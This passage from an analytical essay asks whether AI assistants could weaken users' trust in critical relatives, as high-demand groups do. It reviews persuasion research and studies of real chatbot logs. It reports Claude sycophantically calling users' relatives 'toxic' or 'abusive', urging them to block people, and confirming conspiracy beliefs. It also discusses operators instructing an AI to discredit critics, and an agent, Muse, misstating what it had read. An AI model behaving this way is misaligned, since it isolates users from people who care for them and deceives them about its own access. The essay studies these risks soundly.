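In the second experiment, with 620 adults, the researchers used a longer passage describing how AI can invent experts and statistics, and an article that contained invented experts and statistics. Trust fell again. The article's influence fell slightly (d = 0.25), but the change was not statistically significant. A short fact-check after the article reduced its influence significantly (d = 0.36), though the effects of the passage and the fact-check did not differ reliably. When people received both the passage and the fact-check, the researchers could no longer detect influence from the article.

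Spearing and colleagues suggest that participants had become suspicious but didn't know enough economics to see what was wrong with the arguments. A group member could be in the same position if her teacher persuades her that her sister is unreliable and her sister then asks where the donations go. She may trust her sister less but still have no answer. The teacher's warning would probably work better if someone in the group gave her an answer afterwards, as the fact-check did.

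The experiments only loosely resemble a family's situation, because participants had no relationship with ChatGPT, read one article, and answered questions about it after a one-minute word puzzle. The second experiment also doesn't rule out a small effect from discrediting a source by itself. But the experiments show that lower trust in a speaker doesn't establish that the speaker has lost influence, and much of the other research measures only trust.

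Discrediting a speaker after the message, as an AI interpreter usually would, has a better record. Ecker, Prike and colleagues (2024), in *Don't believe them! Reducing misinformation influence through source discreditation*, gave 292 people five invented news reports. In one, a health researcher recommended a drug for menopause symptoms. In some versions, a gynaecologist then revealed that the drug's manufacturer had funded the researcher. This reduced readers' reliance on the claim, though less than a direct correction did, and the two together worked best. But the revelation came with advice to disregard the claim, so the experiment doesn't show how readers would have responded to the funding alone.

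In their second experiment, Ecker and colleagues found that pointing out a person's poor track record also worked. The earlier studies they review had mixed results. In one, accusing a scientist of fraud or a conflict of interest reduced belief in the scientist's claims as much as challenging the claims directly, while calling the scientist sloppy had no effect. In another, discrediting opponents of vaccination did nothing to correct people's beliefs about vaccines. Other researchers have found that pointing out a health source's lack of expertise works.

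If a critic's motives matter more than her competence, Scientology's description of a suppressive person as "terrified of anyone becoming stronger" should discredit a critic more effectively than telling a member that her sister has never studied the teaching. The evidence for this is thin, though, and no experiment in this literature resembles Nichiren's explanation that a devil is speaking through the critic.

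### Attacks on the press

Politicians who accuse journalists of lying are also trying to discredit a source, and their audiences, like group members, often already have loyalties. In *Populist attitudes and politicians' disinformation accusations* (2022), a survey experiment with 1,330 people, such accusations lowered trust in the accused news outlet and made its message seem less accurate. They hardly affected trust in the politician who made them, although Butzer argued that people who hear a warning about disagreement should have less trust in the person who gives it.

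Their distrust also stayed fairly narrow, and only people with strong populist attitudes became less trusting of the media in general. *We can't trust them*, an experiment with 428 participants, measured factual relativism, roughly the view that there are no objective facts. Attacks on the mainstream media had no direct effect on this view across the whole sample, but they likewise had most effect on people who already distrusted the media. By analogy, a teacher's remarks about a member's sister might have more effect if the member already finds her interfering.

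In these studies, the attack often appears alongside the news. For example, *Short but Critical* (Bos, Egelhofer and Lecheler, 2023) used tweets in which a politician reposted a news message and disparaged it, and concluded that such attacks undermine the message's credibility. But in one experiment on President Trump's "fake news" tweets, exposure to them had no direct effect on how people judged a news story. In another, people who read more of the tweets found a story about hurricane victims, and its author, more credible.

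Local news is a closer comparison to a relative, because many people feel attached to their local paper or station. Researchers who surveyed 3,653 people thought this attachment might protect local outlets from politicians' attacks. According to PsyPost's *New study shows local news is vulnerable to partisan attacks*, the attachment did not make them safe. Affection for a source may therefore protect it less than families would hope, although a bond with a relative who has known someone since childhood differs from attachment to a newspaper.

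Research on extremism has mostly tried to protect people from recruiters. Braddock, in *Vaccinating against hate*, gave some of 357 Americans an inoculation message before they read left-wing or right-wing extremist propaganda. Recipients found the extremist group less credible, which was associated with less intention to support it. They also showed more reactance, the resistance people feel when someone seems to be pushing them, and this too reduced their intended support. The apparent source of the inoculation message made no detectable difference.

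An extremist group could use the same technique on its recruits, warning them about what parents and teachers will say and giving them answers. The method doesn't require the person using it to be right. But no experiments appear to have tested how well extremist groups inoculate their own members.

### Better judgement or more suspicion

Many recent inoculation experiments use games or short videos to teach people the techniques of misleading news, such as stirring up fear or inventing experts. Participants then rate true and false headlines. If they rate false headlines as less reliable than before, they may have become better at spotting them or more suspicious of headlines in general.

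Suppose someone rejects 50 of 100 false headlines and 20 of 100 true ones. After playing a game, she rejects 70 of the false ones. If she still rejects only 20 of the true ones, her judgement has improved. If she now rejects 40 of them, she is hardly any better at telling the two apart and has mostly become harder to convince. In signal detection theory, which separates these two changes, the first is better discrimination and the second is a shift in response bias.

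In 2023, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham applied this method to earlier studies of inoculation games. They concluded that the games had not made players better at telling true headlines from false ones, but had made them more likely to call any headline false. Pfander cites their paper in *Belief in & interventions against misinformation* to explain why such treatments might do harm if they make people sceptical of news in general.

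Proponents of inoculation answered with a much larger analysis. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025), in *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation*, reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that both games and videos consistently improved discrimination. They also reported that this happened "without inducing response bias", in a passage quoted by Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, who counts only eight studies in the original reanalysis. Sander van der Linden, one of the meta-analysis's authors, helped to develop some of the games. (This is a fact about a speaker, and readers can decide how much to discount the result for it.)

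The larger analysis hasn't settled the matter. Another team pooled individual data from 30 experiments with 30,530 participants and found that neither inoculation nor media literacy training improved discrimination. Such analyses can disagree because they include different experiments and compare different treatments. In March 2026, the systematic review *An Analysis of Studies Testing Digital Interventions to Inoculate Against Misinformation* noted that the games and videos apply several recent extensions of inoculation theory in new ways. Results for one of them may not apply to another, or to a method like McGuire's.

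The evidence of harm is clearer for vague talk about deception than for lessons in how deception works. In an experiment by Van Duyn and Collier (2019), reported in *Priming and Fake News*, people who had seen politicians and other prominent figures discussing fake news trusted the media less and were worse at recognising real news. PsyPost's *Study shows how efforts to combat misinformation might undermine trust* reports that misinformation and warnings about it both made people more inclined to suspect deception. A teacher who says outsiders are hostile, without explaining how to recognise a bad argument, is giving a warning much closer to the vague kind.

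General suspicion would both help and harm a high-demand group, because a member who distrusted everybody would also distrust her teacher. The experiments on accusations against the press found that an accuser could lower trust in an opponent without losing his own standing, which makes them more relevant to echo chambers than the headline studies.

The headline studies also depend on the researchers knowing which headlines are true. To test whether a doctrine about critics damages members' judgement, researchers would have to show them both accurate and inaccurate criticisms of the group. A member who rejected only the inaccurate ones would have learned something useful from the doctrine. If she rejected both equally, the doctrine would have stopped her from taking accurate criticism seriously, even if it also kept her from believing some false rumours.

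### From strangers to sisters

No published experiment seems to have discredited a participant's own friend or relative in advance and then measured that person's influence, partly because it would be unethical to tell a volunteer that her mother is malicious. Wood and Quinn could classify speakers only as peers or as experts and superiors, and the warnings in the studies they reviewed came no more than 15 minutes before the message.

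The nearest substitute for a trusted relative is a source from the participant's own political side. *Gamified inoculation reduces susceptibility to misinformation from political ingroups* (2024) found that people were more easily misled by news from their own side, but that an inoculation game still made them less susceptible. So a lesson in resisting persuasion can work even when people are inclined to trust the speaker. But the players learned about misleading news without being asked to think worse of their own side. A member whose teacher criticises her sister, by contrast, has to choose between two people she trusts, and may resent it.

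Inoculation has also been less successful with a personal commitment. *Inoculating Resolve* (2022) describes a two-phase experiment in which some people received messages meant to protect their New Year's resolutions. The messages made them feel that their resolutions were under threat, which is supposed to trigger resistance. But they were no more confident, or determined to keep their resolutions, than people who had received no message. However, people usually give up resolutions because they are tired or tempted, and seldom because someone has argued them out of it. Some members leave groups for similar reasons, and a warning about critics would not keep them.

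A relative also has many chances to speak. Psychologists have proposed that a speaker's credibility matters less when people have heard a message repeatedly or know a lot about its subject, because they can then judge the message better themselves. A member knows better than anyone how she has been sleeping, and if her sister comments on it every month, she can notice each time whether the comment is true.

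People who at first discount a message because of its source can also find it more persuasive later, as if they had remembered the argument and forgotten why they dismissed it. Psychologists call this the sleeper effect. A meta-analysis found that it was more likely when people learned about the source's faults after the message. A member who dismissed her sister's question about the donations as jealousy may start to wonder about the money some weeks later, unless someone in the group has since reminded her of her sister's supposed jealousy.

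## What an AI would need in order to interpret a person's outside conversations

Suppose Nina has spent the spring planning, with an AI's help, to leave her hospital job and open a pottery studio. Her brother texts that she has gone quiet, that he is scared she is rushing into this, and that he would like to talk before she hands in her notice. If she asks the AI about the message before calling him, its answer could change how seriously she takes it, even if they then have a long, friendly call.

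To weaken outsiders' criticism as pre-emptive reframing may do, an AI interpreter would have to meet roughly five conditions:

1. It learns what the other person said.
2. It comments on the conversation, before or after it happens.
3. The user trusts its reading over the speaker on the point in dispute.
4. Its readings lean the same way across most of the user's relationships.
5. It remembers earlier conversations, so that each reading can build on the last.

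An AI can meet some of these requirements without meeting the others. For example, an AI that reads every message Nina gets but comments only on dates and addresses is unlikely to reduce her brother's influence.

### A brother's message

Nina could paste in the message, or the AI could read it through an account she has connected. *Epistemic Domination*, by the philosopher Keith Harris, uses its title term for a one-sided ability to control what evidence another person has. Harris argues that when control runs both ways, each party finds it harder to manipulate the other, because each depends on the other for some information. If Nina pastes in messages one at a time, the AI's information about her brother is limited to what she chooses to share. That limits what a scheming AI could do, but it also leaves an honest one with only her side. Once the AI can read her inbox, she has less control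 over what information it has.

The AI then has to comment. It might tell Nina that her brother sounds anxious, and that her plans may unsettle him because he has stayed in a job he dislikes. Before Sunday lunch, it might remind her that he will probably bring up the studio and suggest keeping to lighter subjects. This resembles the advice Scientologists receive to talk with a hostile relative about roads and weather. Even an AI that waits for Nina to ask about his message could affect how she hears him on Sunday.

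Nina has known her brother for thirty years, so it isn't obvious why she would take an AI's word about him. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues, 2026) suggests some reasons. A chatbot usually gives one fluent answer where a search engine would list several sources, and it rarely signals that the answer is open to dispute. The paper also describes people who catch a chatbot's errors on subjects they know well but still trust it on subjects they don't. Nina would notice if the AI got her brother's age wrong, but she can't easily check whether he envies her. However, the paper bases its argument on other people's studies and doesn't measure whether anyone trusts a chatbot over a relative.

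If the AI calls Nina's brother anxious, that alone doesn't show that it is biased, because he may well be. If it also calls her mother controlling and a colleague envious, but takes a friend who loves the studio at her word, each judgement could still be right. But Nina should worry that the AI attributes criticism to her critics' motives and support to her supporters' good sense. She could test this by rewriting her brother's message to encourage her and checking whether the AI still looks for a motive behind it.

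Memory would let the AI develop its view of Nina's brother over months. OpenAI's June 2026 announcement, *Dreaming*, describes a background process that builds ChatGPT's memory from many past chats, including details the user never asked it to remember. The process also updates old entries, so a trip planned for July becomes a trip taken in July. Users can read a summary of these memories and correct it. The announcement's examples of preferences ChatGPT should follow include "don't bring up Stan again". If Nina mentioned her brother only on the three evenings when she was angry with him, the memory could be accurate in every detail and still misrepresent him.

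Memory is probably the least necessary of the five conditions. A chatbot that flattered Nina every day but remembered nothing from previous days might still reach much the same conclusions about her brother each time, and she would remember them.

### Products that can reach private conversations

People have been able to paste text messages into chatbots for years. By late 2026, several kinds of product could also access a conversation without the user pasting it in.

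Some AI assistants summarise messages or draft replies. According to Engadget's *OpenAI releases a new ChatGPT tool for all things work related*, ChatGPT can review a user's updates on the workplace chat service Slack and summarise the messages they received. Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot* recommends letting OpenAI's personal agent pick out emails that need a response and draft the replies, but not send them. One reason it gives is that the agent won't necessarily "appreciate the nuances of your relationship" with the other person.

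A person may read a summary before the message, or instead of it. "Your brother has concerns about the studio and would like a call" would accurately summarize the text to Nina, but it would leave out that he is scared and that she has gone quiet, which may be the parts most likely to move her.

Wearable recorders extend this to speech. In October 2026, Amazon introduced two Bee devices, a wristband and a card that sticks to the back of a phone, which turn conversations into summaries, reminders and "insights". One of the company's examples is a phone call in which relatives or friends plan a holiday. The devices can also recommend "personalized goals and actions" and draft follow-up emails, according to CBS News' *Amazon launches new "personal AI" devices that can listen to your conversations*. TechRadar's *Amazon's Bee AI assistant is now a wearable listening device* mentions similar recap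 features on the newest Apple Watches. Each time users start recording a call, Amazon prompts them to get permission from the other people on it, so Nina's brother should know about the device, but he wouldn't know how it had summed him up.

Marketplace's *What it's like to have an AI wearable record everything you say* (2025) features early users of another recorder, the Limitless Pendant. Karynn Ikeda and Philipp Comans, married software engineers near Sacramento, recorded their evenings together, including their fights. The AI often mistook one of them for the other and didn't really understand sarcasm, both serious faults when interpreting a quarrel. But Ikeda valued the recordings because they captured the "deeply unflattering" things she said when she was being defensive. An AI used this way could lead a person to take her husband's complaints more seriously.

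Maclean Dunkin, a 19-year-old engineer at Limitless, wore the pendant on a date, with the date's knowledge, and has asked the AI how his dates could go better. He asked the AI because friends hear only his version of the evening, which may be biased. That is a good reason to consult a recording, but it could also lead someone to trust the AI's interpretation over a friend's.

Personal agents have the widest access. Meta launched its agent, Muse, in September 2026. *Introducing Muse* (Meta, 2026) describes an agent that can read a person's mail if they allow it, chat with them in WhatsApp, act on details they mentioned only once and make suggestions unprompted. OpenAI launched its agents, Dots, the same month. They can work with more than 4,000 apps and do background research with read-only tools, according to Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents*. OpenAI first offered Dots only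 on its more expensive plans, but *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that the company extended them to ChatGPT Plus subscribers on 2 December at no extra cost.

Both companies let users choose which accounts to connect, so many people with an agent will never show it a relative's messages. Users may also lose track of what they have allowed. Jason Aten, a columnist for *Inc.*, was texting a podcast co-host about new iPhones when Muse sent him a notification suggesting that the conversation would make a good column. TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer's private messages without permission* quotes him as remembering that he had explicitly refused access to his messages. NDTV Profit's *Meta Pushes Back On Muse Privacy Claims, Says Message Access Requires Permissions* reports Meta's reply that Muse can't read messages until a user has turned on two separate settings. In Engadget's *Don't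 let the adorable AI agents fool you*, Aten answered that a product shouldn't surprise people like this, even if he had turned the settings on unknowingly.

Muse commented on a private conversation without being asked, whoever is right about the permissions. It also told Aten that it had learned of the conversation from his phone's notifications, which both he and Meta rejected, so a user can't rely on an agent's own account of what it has read. Muse's comment was about a column, however, and offered no opinion of the co-host.

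### Fixed doctrine and tailored readings

A group's doctrine about critics has to suit thousands of families, most of whom the teacher hasn't met when he passes it on. An AI advising Nina can mention that her brother lost money on a café six years ago. This is more persuasive than a remark about families in general, and it may also be a better reason to discount what her brother says.

But much of that information comes from Nina. Suppose she told the AI in April that her brother panics about money, and in June it explains his message that way. She may feel that a second observer agrees with her, when the AI is only repeating what she told it.

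An AI can also change its interpretation after the event. Nichiren's prediction of opposition could have failed, but an AI that only explains each event after it happens makes no prediction that could fail. It can attribute the brother's worry on Monday to anxiety, his silence on Wednesday to sulking and his kindness on Friday to an attempt to win Nina over. She could guard against this by asking the AI on Monday what he would do next if he were merely anxious, and what he would do if he had spotted a real problem.

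The AI can also revise its interpretation in her brother's favor. If Nina mentions that he has seen the lease and that the rent doubles in the second year, the AI can tell her he has a point. A teacher who has spent twenty years saying that relatives are under a devil's influence would find it much harder to make an exception for one of them.

Anyone can read the Church of Scientology's handbook or SGI-USA's exam questions, so a member's relative can learn how the group explains opposition and prepare an answer. Nina's brother is worse off in this respect because he can't read what the AI told her unless she shows him.

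She may not feel any need to, because nothing seems to be missing. Harris observes in *On Epistemic Domination*, on the Blog of the APA, that heavy-handed control of information tends to be obvious and drives people to look for alternatives. Some authoritarian governments therefore prefer "porous censorship", which makes unwelcome material inconvenient to find without banning it. An AI interpreter would be even less obtrusive, because the brother's full message stays on Nina's phone.

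### How many objections the AI would have to neutralize

Suppose Nina is 70% confident that the studio is a good idea, and ten people independently tell her that it isn't. Each objection has a likelihood ratio of 0.375, like the sister's in the earlier example, unless the AI neutralizes it by persuading Nina that the person would have objected as readily to a good plan as to a bad one.

Nina's 70% confidence that the plan is good means odds of 7 to 3, or 2.33. Each objection that gets through multiplies the odds by 0.375, and each one that the AI neutralizes leaves them unchanged. If the AI neutralizes all ten, her confidence stays at 70%. If one gets through, the odds fall to 0.875 and her confidence falls to 47%. If two get through, her confidence falls to 25%. Without the AI, all ten would get through, and her confidence would fall to about 1 in 7,800.

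So an AI that neutralizes nine objections out of ten still leaves Nina thinking the plan is more likely bad than good. If it has a 90% chance of neutralizing each objection, independently of the others, it has only a 35% chance of neutralizing all ten and a 26% chance of missing two or more. Groups that rely on doctrine face the same difficulty whenever members go home, which may be one reason some of them also restrict contact.

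The AI also has to hear about the objections. If seven people write to Nina and three speak to her in the kitchen, an AI that sees only her messages misses the three spoken objections, and her confidence falls to 11%. A wearable recorder could record those conversations, or Nina could tell the AI about them afterwards.

An AI can neutralize everyone's objections more easily when the objections overlap or come from few people. If her brother's call is the only reason her mother is worried, an explanation that neutralizes his objection also neutralizes most of her mother's. Ghosh and colleagues cite research finding that people with smaller social networks are more likely to seek companionship from chatbots. For someone with only two close relationships, an AI with the same 90% success rate would have an 81% chance of neutralizing both objections.

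### Lowering trust in the speaker

The AI might instead leave Nina unsure whether to rely on her brother at all. Harris explains the standard distinction between evidence that rebuts a claim, by giving a reason to think it false, and evidence that undercuts it, by giving a reason to doubt its source. If the AI replies that Nina's savings would cover a slow first year, it rebuts her brother's worry about money, and the same reply applies to anyone else who shares that worry. Telling her that he exaggerates undercuts him on every subject, so she may discount his next nine messages without asking about them. But this doesn't weaken her mother's objection unless the AI has also undercut her mother.

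Distrust is usually partial. Suppose the AI leaves Nina thinking it equally likely that her brother's judgement is as good as she used to believe or that he would object to anything. The likelihood ratio of his objection then rises from 0.375 to about 0.69. If she thinks there is only a one-in-five chance that his judgement is good, the ratio rises to 0.875. The table shows her confidence in the plan if the AI equally lowers her trust in everyone who objects.

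| People who object | Full trust | Half trust | One-fifth trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 62% | 67% |
| 2 | 25% | 52% | 64% |
| 5 | 2% | 26% | 54% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 5% | 38% |

With one or two critics, lowering trust protects Nina's confidence quite well. With ten, even severe distrust doesn't keep her confidence above 50%, because so many people would be unlikely to object independently if the plan were good. To stay above 50%, she would need to believe that the critics had talked to one another or that their objections had some other common cause, such as a single devil influencing them all.

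Distrust also matters little when Nina can check a point herself. If her brother asks whether she has read the clause about the second year's rent, she can open the lease, and it doesn't matter whether he is an anxious man. Experiments by Spearing and colleagues suggest that a source can also lose trust without losing much influence.

### Why the effect might be weak

The arithmetic treats relatives only as sources of testimony, but they also provide help and care. Nina's brother might turn up with a van to move the kiln and ask over lunch how she has been sleeping. Ghosh and colleagues argue that care depends on responsibility, reciprocity and the possibility of repair, while a chatbot offers "responsiveness without obligation". An AI could suggest that the brother is helping in order to put Nina in his debt, but this is a much harsher claim than saying he is anxious, and thirty years of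 favours are evidence against it.

Friends and relatives may also notice and respond. If Nina's replies become oddly smooth, or she starts telling her brother about his fear of change, he can ask her where she got the idea. He can then sit down with Nina and tell the AI his side, which a group member's relative can seldom do with her teacher. If the AI promptly agrees with him, Nina has reason to doubt its earlier answers. But all this depends on him suspecting that an AI is involved, and a polite message gives him little reason to suspect it.

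Nina might use several AIs. Muse and Dots already compete with Google's Gemini Spark, as CBS News notes in *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. Harris argues that rival parties usually weaken one another's control over a person's evidence, although someone caught between them may end up with no idea whom to trust. But a second AI may not be much of a rival. Ghosh and colleagues cite an experiment in which models of different sizes, from different developers, all gave one of the same two answers when asked for a metaphor about time. Nina would also probably describe her brother to both AIs in the same words.

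An AI differs most from a high-demand group in that it supplies no community, which seemed to matter more in the field studies than any teaching about outsiders. Nina's AI doesn't introduce her to a dozen people who share her hopes for the studio and would call her if she stopped using it. It may provide some of the attention that friends would. Ghosh and colleagues cite a study in which people benefited from companionable conversation with either a person or an AI because they felt attended to. Even so, an AI seems more likely to tip a decision that Nina is already close to making than to hold her for years to a commitment that requires great sacrifice.

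### Flattery, engagement and deliberate aims

If an AI is biased against Nina's critics, the cause could be sycophancy, a design that keeps people talking, or a deliberate aim of whoever runs it. Each cause would produce a different pattern.

A sycophantic AI adopts its user's view of other people. It calls Nina's brother controlling when she is annoyed with him, then perceptive when she writes the next day that she feels guilty and thinks he was right. Its interpretations would lean the same way across her relationships only because hers did, and they would tend to entrench whatever she already believed. This can happen without anyone intending it, as in Harris's example of a misinformed parent who means well and still leaves a child with misleading evidence.

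An AI designed for engagement would tend to keep Nina talking to it, whichever side she took. It might analyse her brother's text at length and offer to draft three replies when the best advice was to ring him. It might do the same with a message from the friend who loves the studio, since an evening with her is also an evening away from the app. Ghosh and colleagues point out that chatbots often end an answer by offering choices for what to do next, and tend to respond in a cooperative, "yes-and" manner that keeps people engaged. But longer conversations don't always benefit the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Ortiz that Dots started with a limited release partly because they use so much computing power. A subscriber who pays a flat fee costs the company more the longer she talks.

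An operator, the company or group that deploys an AI and sets its instructions, could also tell the AI how to treat particular critics. A high-demand group could give members an assistant that uses the group's doctrine to explain their parents' worries, and a network marketing company could offer one that attributes doubts about earnings to negativity. The slant would then depend on the subject, so it would appear even when the user agreed with the critic and disappear when the critic was complaining about something else. Meta says that Muse doesn't share people's conversations with its advertising systems, but that doesn't affect how Muse interprets a message.

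Researchers could separate these causes by changing one thing at a time, such as the user's stated opinion, whether the other person is inviting her out, or whether the criticism affects the operator's interests. The causes can also combine. For example, a company might notice that its AI flatters people and choose not to fix this because they keep coming back. Nina's best precaution depends on the cause. If the problem is sycophancy, she could paste in her brother's message without revealing whether she wrote or received it. That wouldn't help if the operator had instructed the AI to discredit people like him, in which case she would do better to ask an AI from a different company, or her brother himself.

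## Records of real conversations between people and AI

Nina and her brother are invented, but real people also tell an AI what their relatives have said and ask what to make of it. Most of these conversations stay private. Researchers have studied some in company logs or in chats that users donated, and lawyers have quoted others in lawsuits after someone died.

### A week of conversations with Claude

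Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed about 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, Anthropic's AI, on its consumer website between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. They were looking for what they call disempowerment, in which a conversation leaves a user with false beliefs, with value judgements that aren't really her own, or acting against her values. A transcript seldom shows what a user values or whether her beliefs are true, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, in three forms:

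- Reality distortion potential: the AI could give the user false beliefs, for example by confirming that her neighbours are spying on her.
- Value judgement distortion potential: the user lets the AI settle moral questions, such as whether her husband is a good man.
- Action distortion potential: the user hands over decisions that ought to reflect her own values, for example by sending a breakup message exactly as the AI wrote it.

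To protect users' privacy, the researchers had AI models read the conversations. A small Claude model first removed conversations with little bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones, leaving 110,233. A larger Claude model then rated each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe on each form. Software grouped similar conversations, and a model summarised each group, using typical phrases in place of users' exact words. The quotations below, from both Claude and its users, are these typical phrases.

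The researchers checked the larger model's ratings of 50 conversations against a person's. The two agreed 74% of the time and were within one level 96% of the time. In a separate check, the small model wrongly removed about 12% of the conversations that the larger one would have rated moderate or severe on at least one form, so the published rates may be somewhat low.

Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for the other two forms was rarer. The rate of moderate or severe potential of any form varied widely by topic. It was below 1% in software development, which made up about 40% of use, and highest in relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%.

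The 8% is the share of conversations about relationships that were rated moderate or severe, and it covers more than cases where Claude turned people against their relatives. It could include a user who had Claude write all her texts to a boyfriend, even if Claude never criticised him. It is also a percentage of conversations, not people. If someone had ten conversations about relationships, each with an independent 8% chance of a moderate or severe rating, she would have a 57% chance of at least one such rating. More likely, some people have many conversations with these ratings and most have none. Sharma and colleagues couldn't tell how the ratings were spread across people, because they analysed each conversation separately.

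### What Claude told users about other people

Among 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe reality distortion potential, the possible distortion was most often about what someone else was thinking or feeling. Claude usually agreed too readily with what the user already suspected, and the user then built on that agreement. Claude seldom invented facts. The potential for distortion grew over the course of most of these conversations.

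The conversations about value judgements were similar. Users most often asked about the character of someone in their life. They nearly always wanted a verdict, with questions such as "am I wrong", and rarely disputed the answer.

These findings cover more than criticism of other people. In one group of conversations, Claude treated glances, emoji and the timing of texts as proof that somebody secretly loved the user, and sometimes wrote out that person's imagined thoughts. It didn't suggest asking the person. A user who wrongly believes that a colleague loves her is misreading him without discounting what he says. Sharma and colleagues don't report how many of the claims about other people's minds were hostile.

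They also didn't measure how many of the claims were false. They told the rating model to count any very confident statement about another person's feelings or motives as potential distortion, because the AI can't know such things. If Claude tells a woman that her husband is certainly abusing her, it may be right, and some people in the sample did describe violence at home. But the rating model, like Claude, had only her account to go on.

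The same instructions give hedged statements a lower rating. If Claude told Nina that her brother "may be feeling anxious about change", the conversation would probably get a mild rating or none, even if Claude said something similar every time he objected. The method is therefore better at finding emphatic verdicts than mild, polite dismissals of a critic, which a family would find hardest to notice.

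### Discounting and severing together

Some of the emphatic verdicts came with advice to end contact, or users decided to end it. The table covers five groups of conversations and lists discounting critics separately from cutting contact with them.

| Other people discussed | Discounting | Severing |
|---|---|---|
| Romantic partners | Claude called them "manipulative" or "narcissistic" | Claude advised "you must leave" or "block them" |
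| Husbands and wives | Claude called their behaviour "gaslighting" or "abuse" | Users planned separations |
| Parents and other family | Claude called them "toxic" or "abusive" | Users made decisions about cutting off contact |
| Colleagues and managers | Claude called them "vultures" or "cowards" | Users resigned or cut contact |
| Supposed persecutors, including relatives | Claude treated ordinary events as proof of a plot | None described |

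In the first four groups, discounting often didn't leave the relationship intact, perhaps because of the kind of explanation Claude gave. Soka Gakkai's talk of devils lets a believer go on treasuring a critical father, but a woman who decides that her boyfriend is a narcissist has a reason to leave. In this respect, Claude's labels are closer to Scientology's "suppressive person", which also comes with a rule about contact.

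However, each row summarises many conversations, so the user who heard "narcissistic" may not be the one who heard "block them". Sharma and colleagues didn't count how often either happened without the other. Leaving can also be the right decision, and a user may have wanted to leave long before she asked Claude about it.

In the last group, users believed that relatives, colleagues or government agencies were conspiring against them, and Claude confirmed these beliefs with phrases such as "SMOKING GUN". Users then built explanations in which all evidence counted as proof of the plot. This is close to what Boudry and Hofhuis call an epistemic black hole, because if such a user's mother told him that nobody was following him, he could take her denial as what a conspirator would say.

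Claude also sometimes discounted the user's own doubts. In one group of conversations about marriages, some users corrected how a husband or wife had been described, or admitted to mixed feelings about them. Claude typically treated this as a sign that the users were playing down abuse. That may have been right in some cases, since abused people do sometimes play it down. But once a woman accepts this explanation, her happy memories of her husband and her reluctance to condemn him no longer count in his favour, and neither would a friend's defence of him.

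Another group of conversations involved people having affairs. Claude described their spouses as "emotionally dead" and their lovers as "soul connections". This resembles the gap in trust that C. Thi Nguyen finds in echo chambers, but here the gap was between a user's trust in a spouse and in a lover, with no community involved.

### What users did next, and how they rated it

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the potential had become real. In 0.048% of conversations, a user seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it, in some cases by ending a relationship or sending a confrontational message. Most of these users still believed it when the conversation ended. In 0.018%, a user had acted on Claude's words and regretted it. Many of these users had sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, and afterwards said things like "it wasn't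 me".

The true rates are probably higher, because someone who regrets a message may not come back to tell the AI. The researchers found no confirmed cases of distorted value judgements, which include verdicts on people's character. But they could detect a case only if the user recognised it and mentioned it in the same conversation, so they would miss a woman who still believed the bad things Claude had persuaded her to think about her sister.

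Some users dismissed their families without Claude's encouragement. In one group with severe reliance on Claude, people consulted it about everything from legal problems to whether to eat or shower first. Some said that family "wouldn't be helpful" or that years of therapy hadn't worked, and some avoided other support even though Claude had recommended it. Their families may really have been no help, but nobody could judge that from the user's account alone. About a quarter of users with moderate or severe reliance had no working support from other people, and most had some.

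The data on ratings and trends come from a different sample of more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025, each of which a user had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential of any of the three forms had a higher proportion of thumbs up than average. This pattern was consistent across topics, so it isn't just a result of people preferring some topics to others. These ratings don't come specifically from the users who dismissed their families. Conversations in which users seemed to have acted on a false belief also scored above average, while those in which they regretted what they had done scored below average.

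An AI trained to earn good ratings might therefore confirm users' suspicions. Sharma and colleagues tested a milder version of this worry. AI companies often train a preference model to predict which replies people will like, then use its scores to train the AI. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, generated 32 answers to each, and picked the answers that a standard preference model scored highest. This neither raised nor lowered the rate of disempowering replies by much.

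In the rated sample, moderate or severe potential became more common over the year, especially from about June 2025. New Claude models came out around then, but users may also have changed, or become more willing to confide in an AI. The researchers couldn't separate these causes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 handled about 62% of the conversations in the December sample. It is now an old model, and other companies' models may behave differently.

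### People who use AI as a companion

Most people use Claude for tasks, so its logs may not represent those who treat an AI as a friend or partner. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied chats from two companion services, Character.AI and Replika. Earlier researchers had surveyed 303 adult users, 167 of whom agreed to donate their conversations. After removing fragments and pure role-play, the team had 114 transcripts from 110 people.

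The team distinguished emotional overreliance from harm. Overreliance meant relying on the AI compulsively or exclusively, or in a way that reduced the user's independence, such as leaving important judgements to it. At least one such behaviour appeared in 63.2% of the transcripts (72 of 114), but in only 9.8% of users' messages. The team could see some harm connected with the relationship in 12 transcripts (10.5%), so overreliance didn't always come with visible harm. Their definition of harm covers personal distress and wider isolation as well as damage to a particular human relationship, so fewer than 12 transcripts may have involved trouble with a relative.

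Among the 63 people whose chats had usable dates, the average history covered 92 days, but the median covered about a tenth of a day, so half of the histories covered a few hours at most. That is too short to see someone's view of her brother change. The donors were also volunteers, and people embarrassed by what they had told the AI about their families might not have volunteered.

Interviews can cover more of a user's life. For *The AI Amplifier Effect*, Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded more than 62 hours of interviews with 30 people from a Chinese-language online community who were in romantic relationships with an AI. They found positive, neutral and negative effects on users' lives, and concluded that the AI amplifies whatever emotional state a person brings to it. It offers little friction because it doesn't need anything from the user and doesn't reject her. If the AI does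 amplify these states, someone who wants to trust people again after a bad relationship might become readier to do so, while someone who has decided that people always let her down might become more certain of it.

Pang and colleagues also review some studies suggesting that companion chatbots can make people behave more helpfully toward others, or support them through social anxiety or the effects of a painful relationship. A shy man who practises a difficult conversation with an AI before having it with his father has used it to strengthen an outside tie. Other studies in their review link companion use to lower wellbeing and more loneliness, particularly among people who confide in the chatbot a great deal. The chatbot may make them lonelier, or lonely people may confide in it more.

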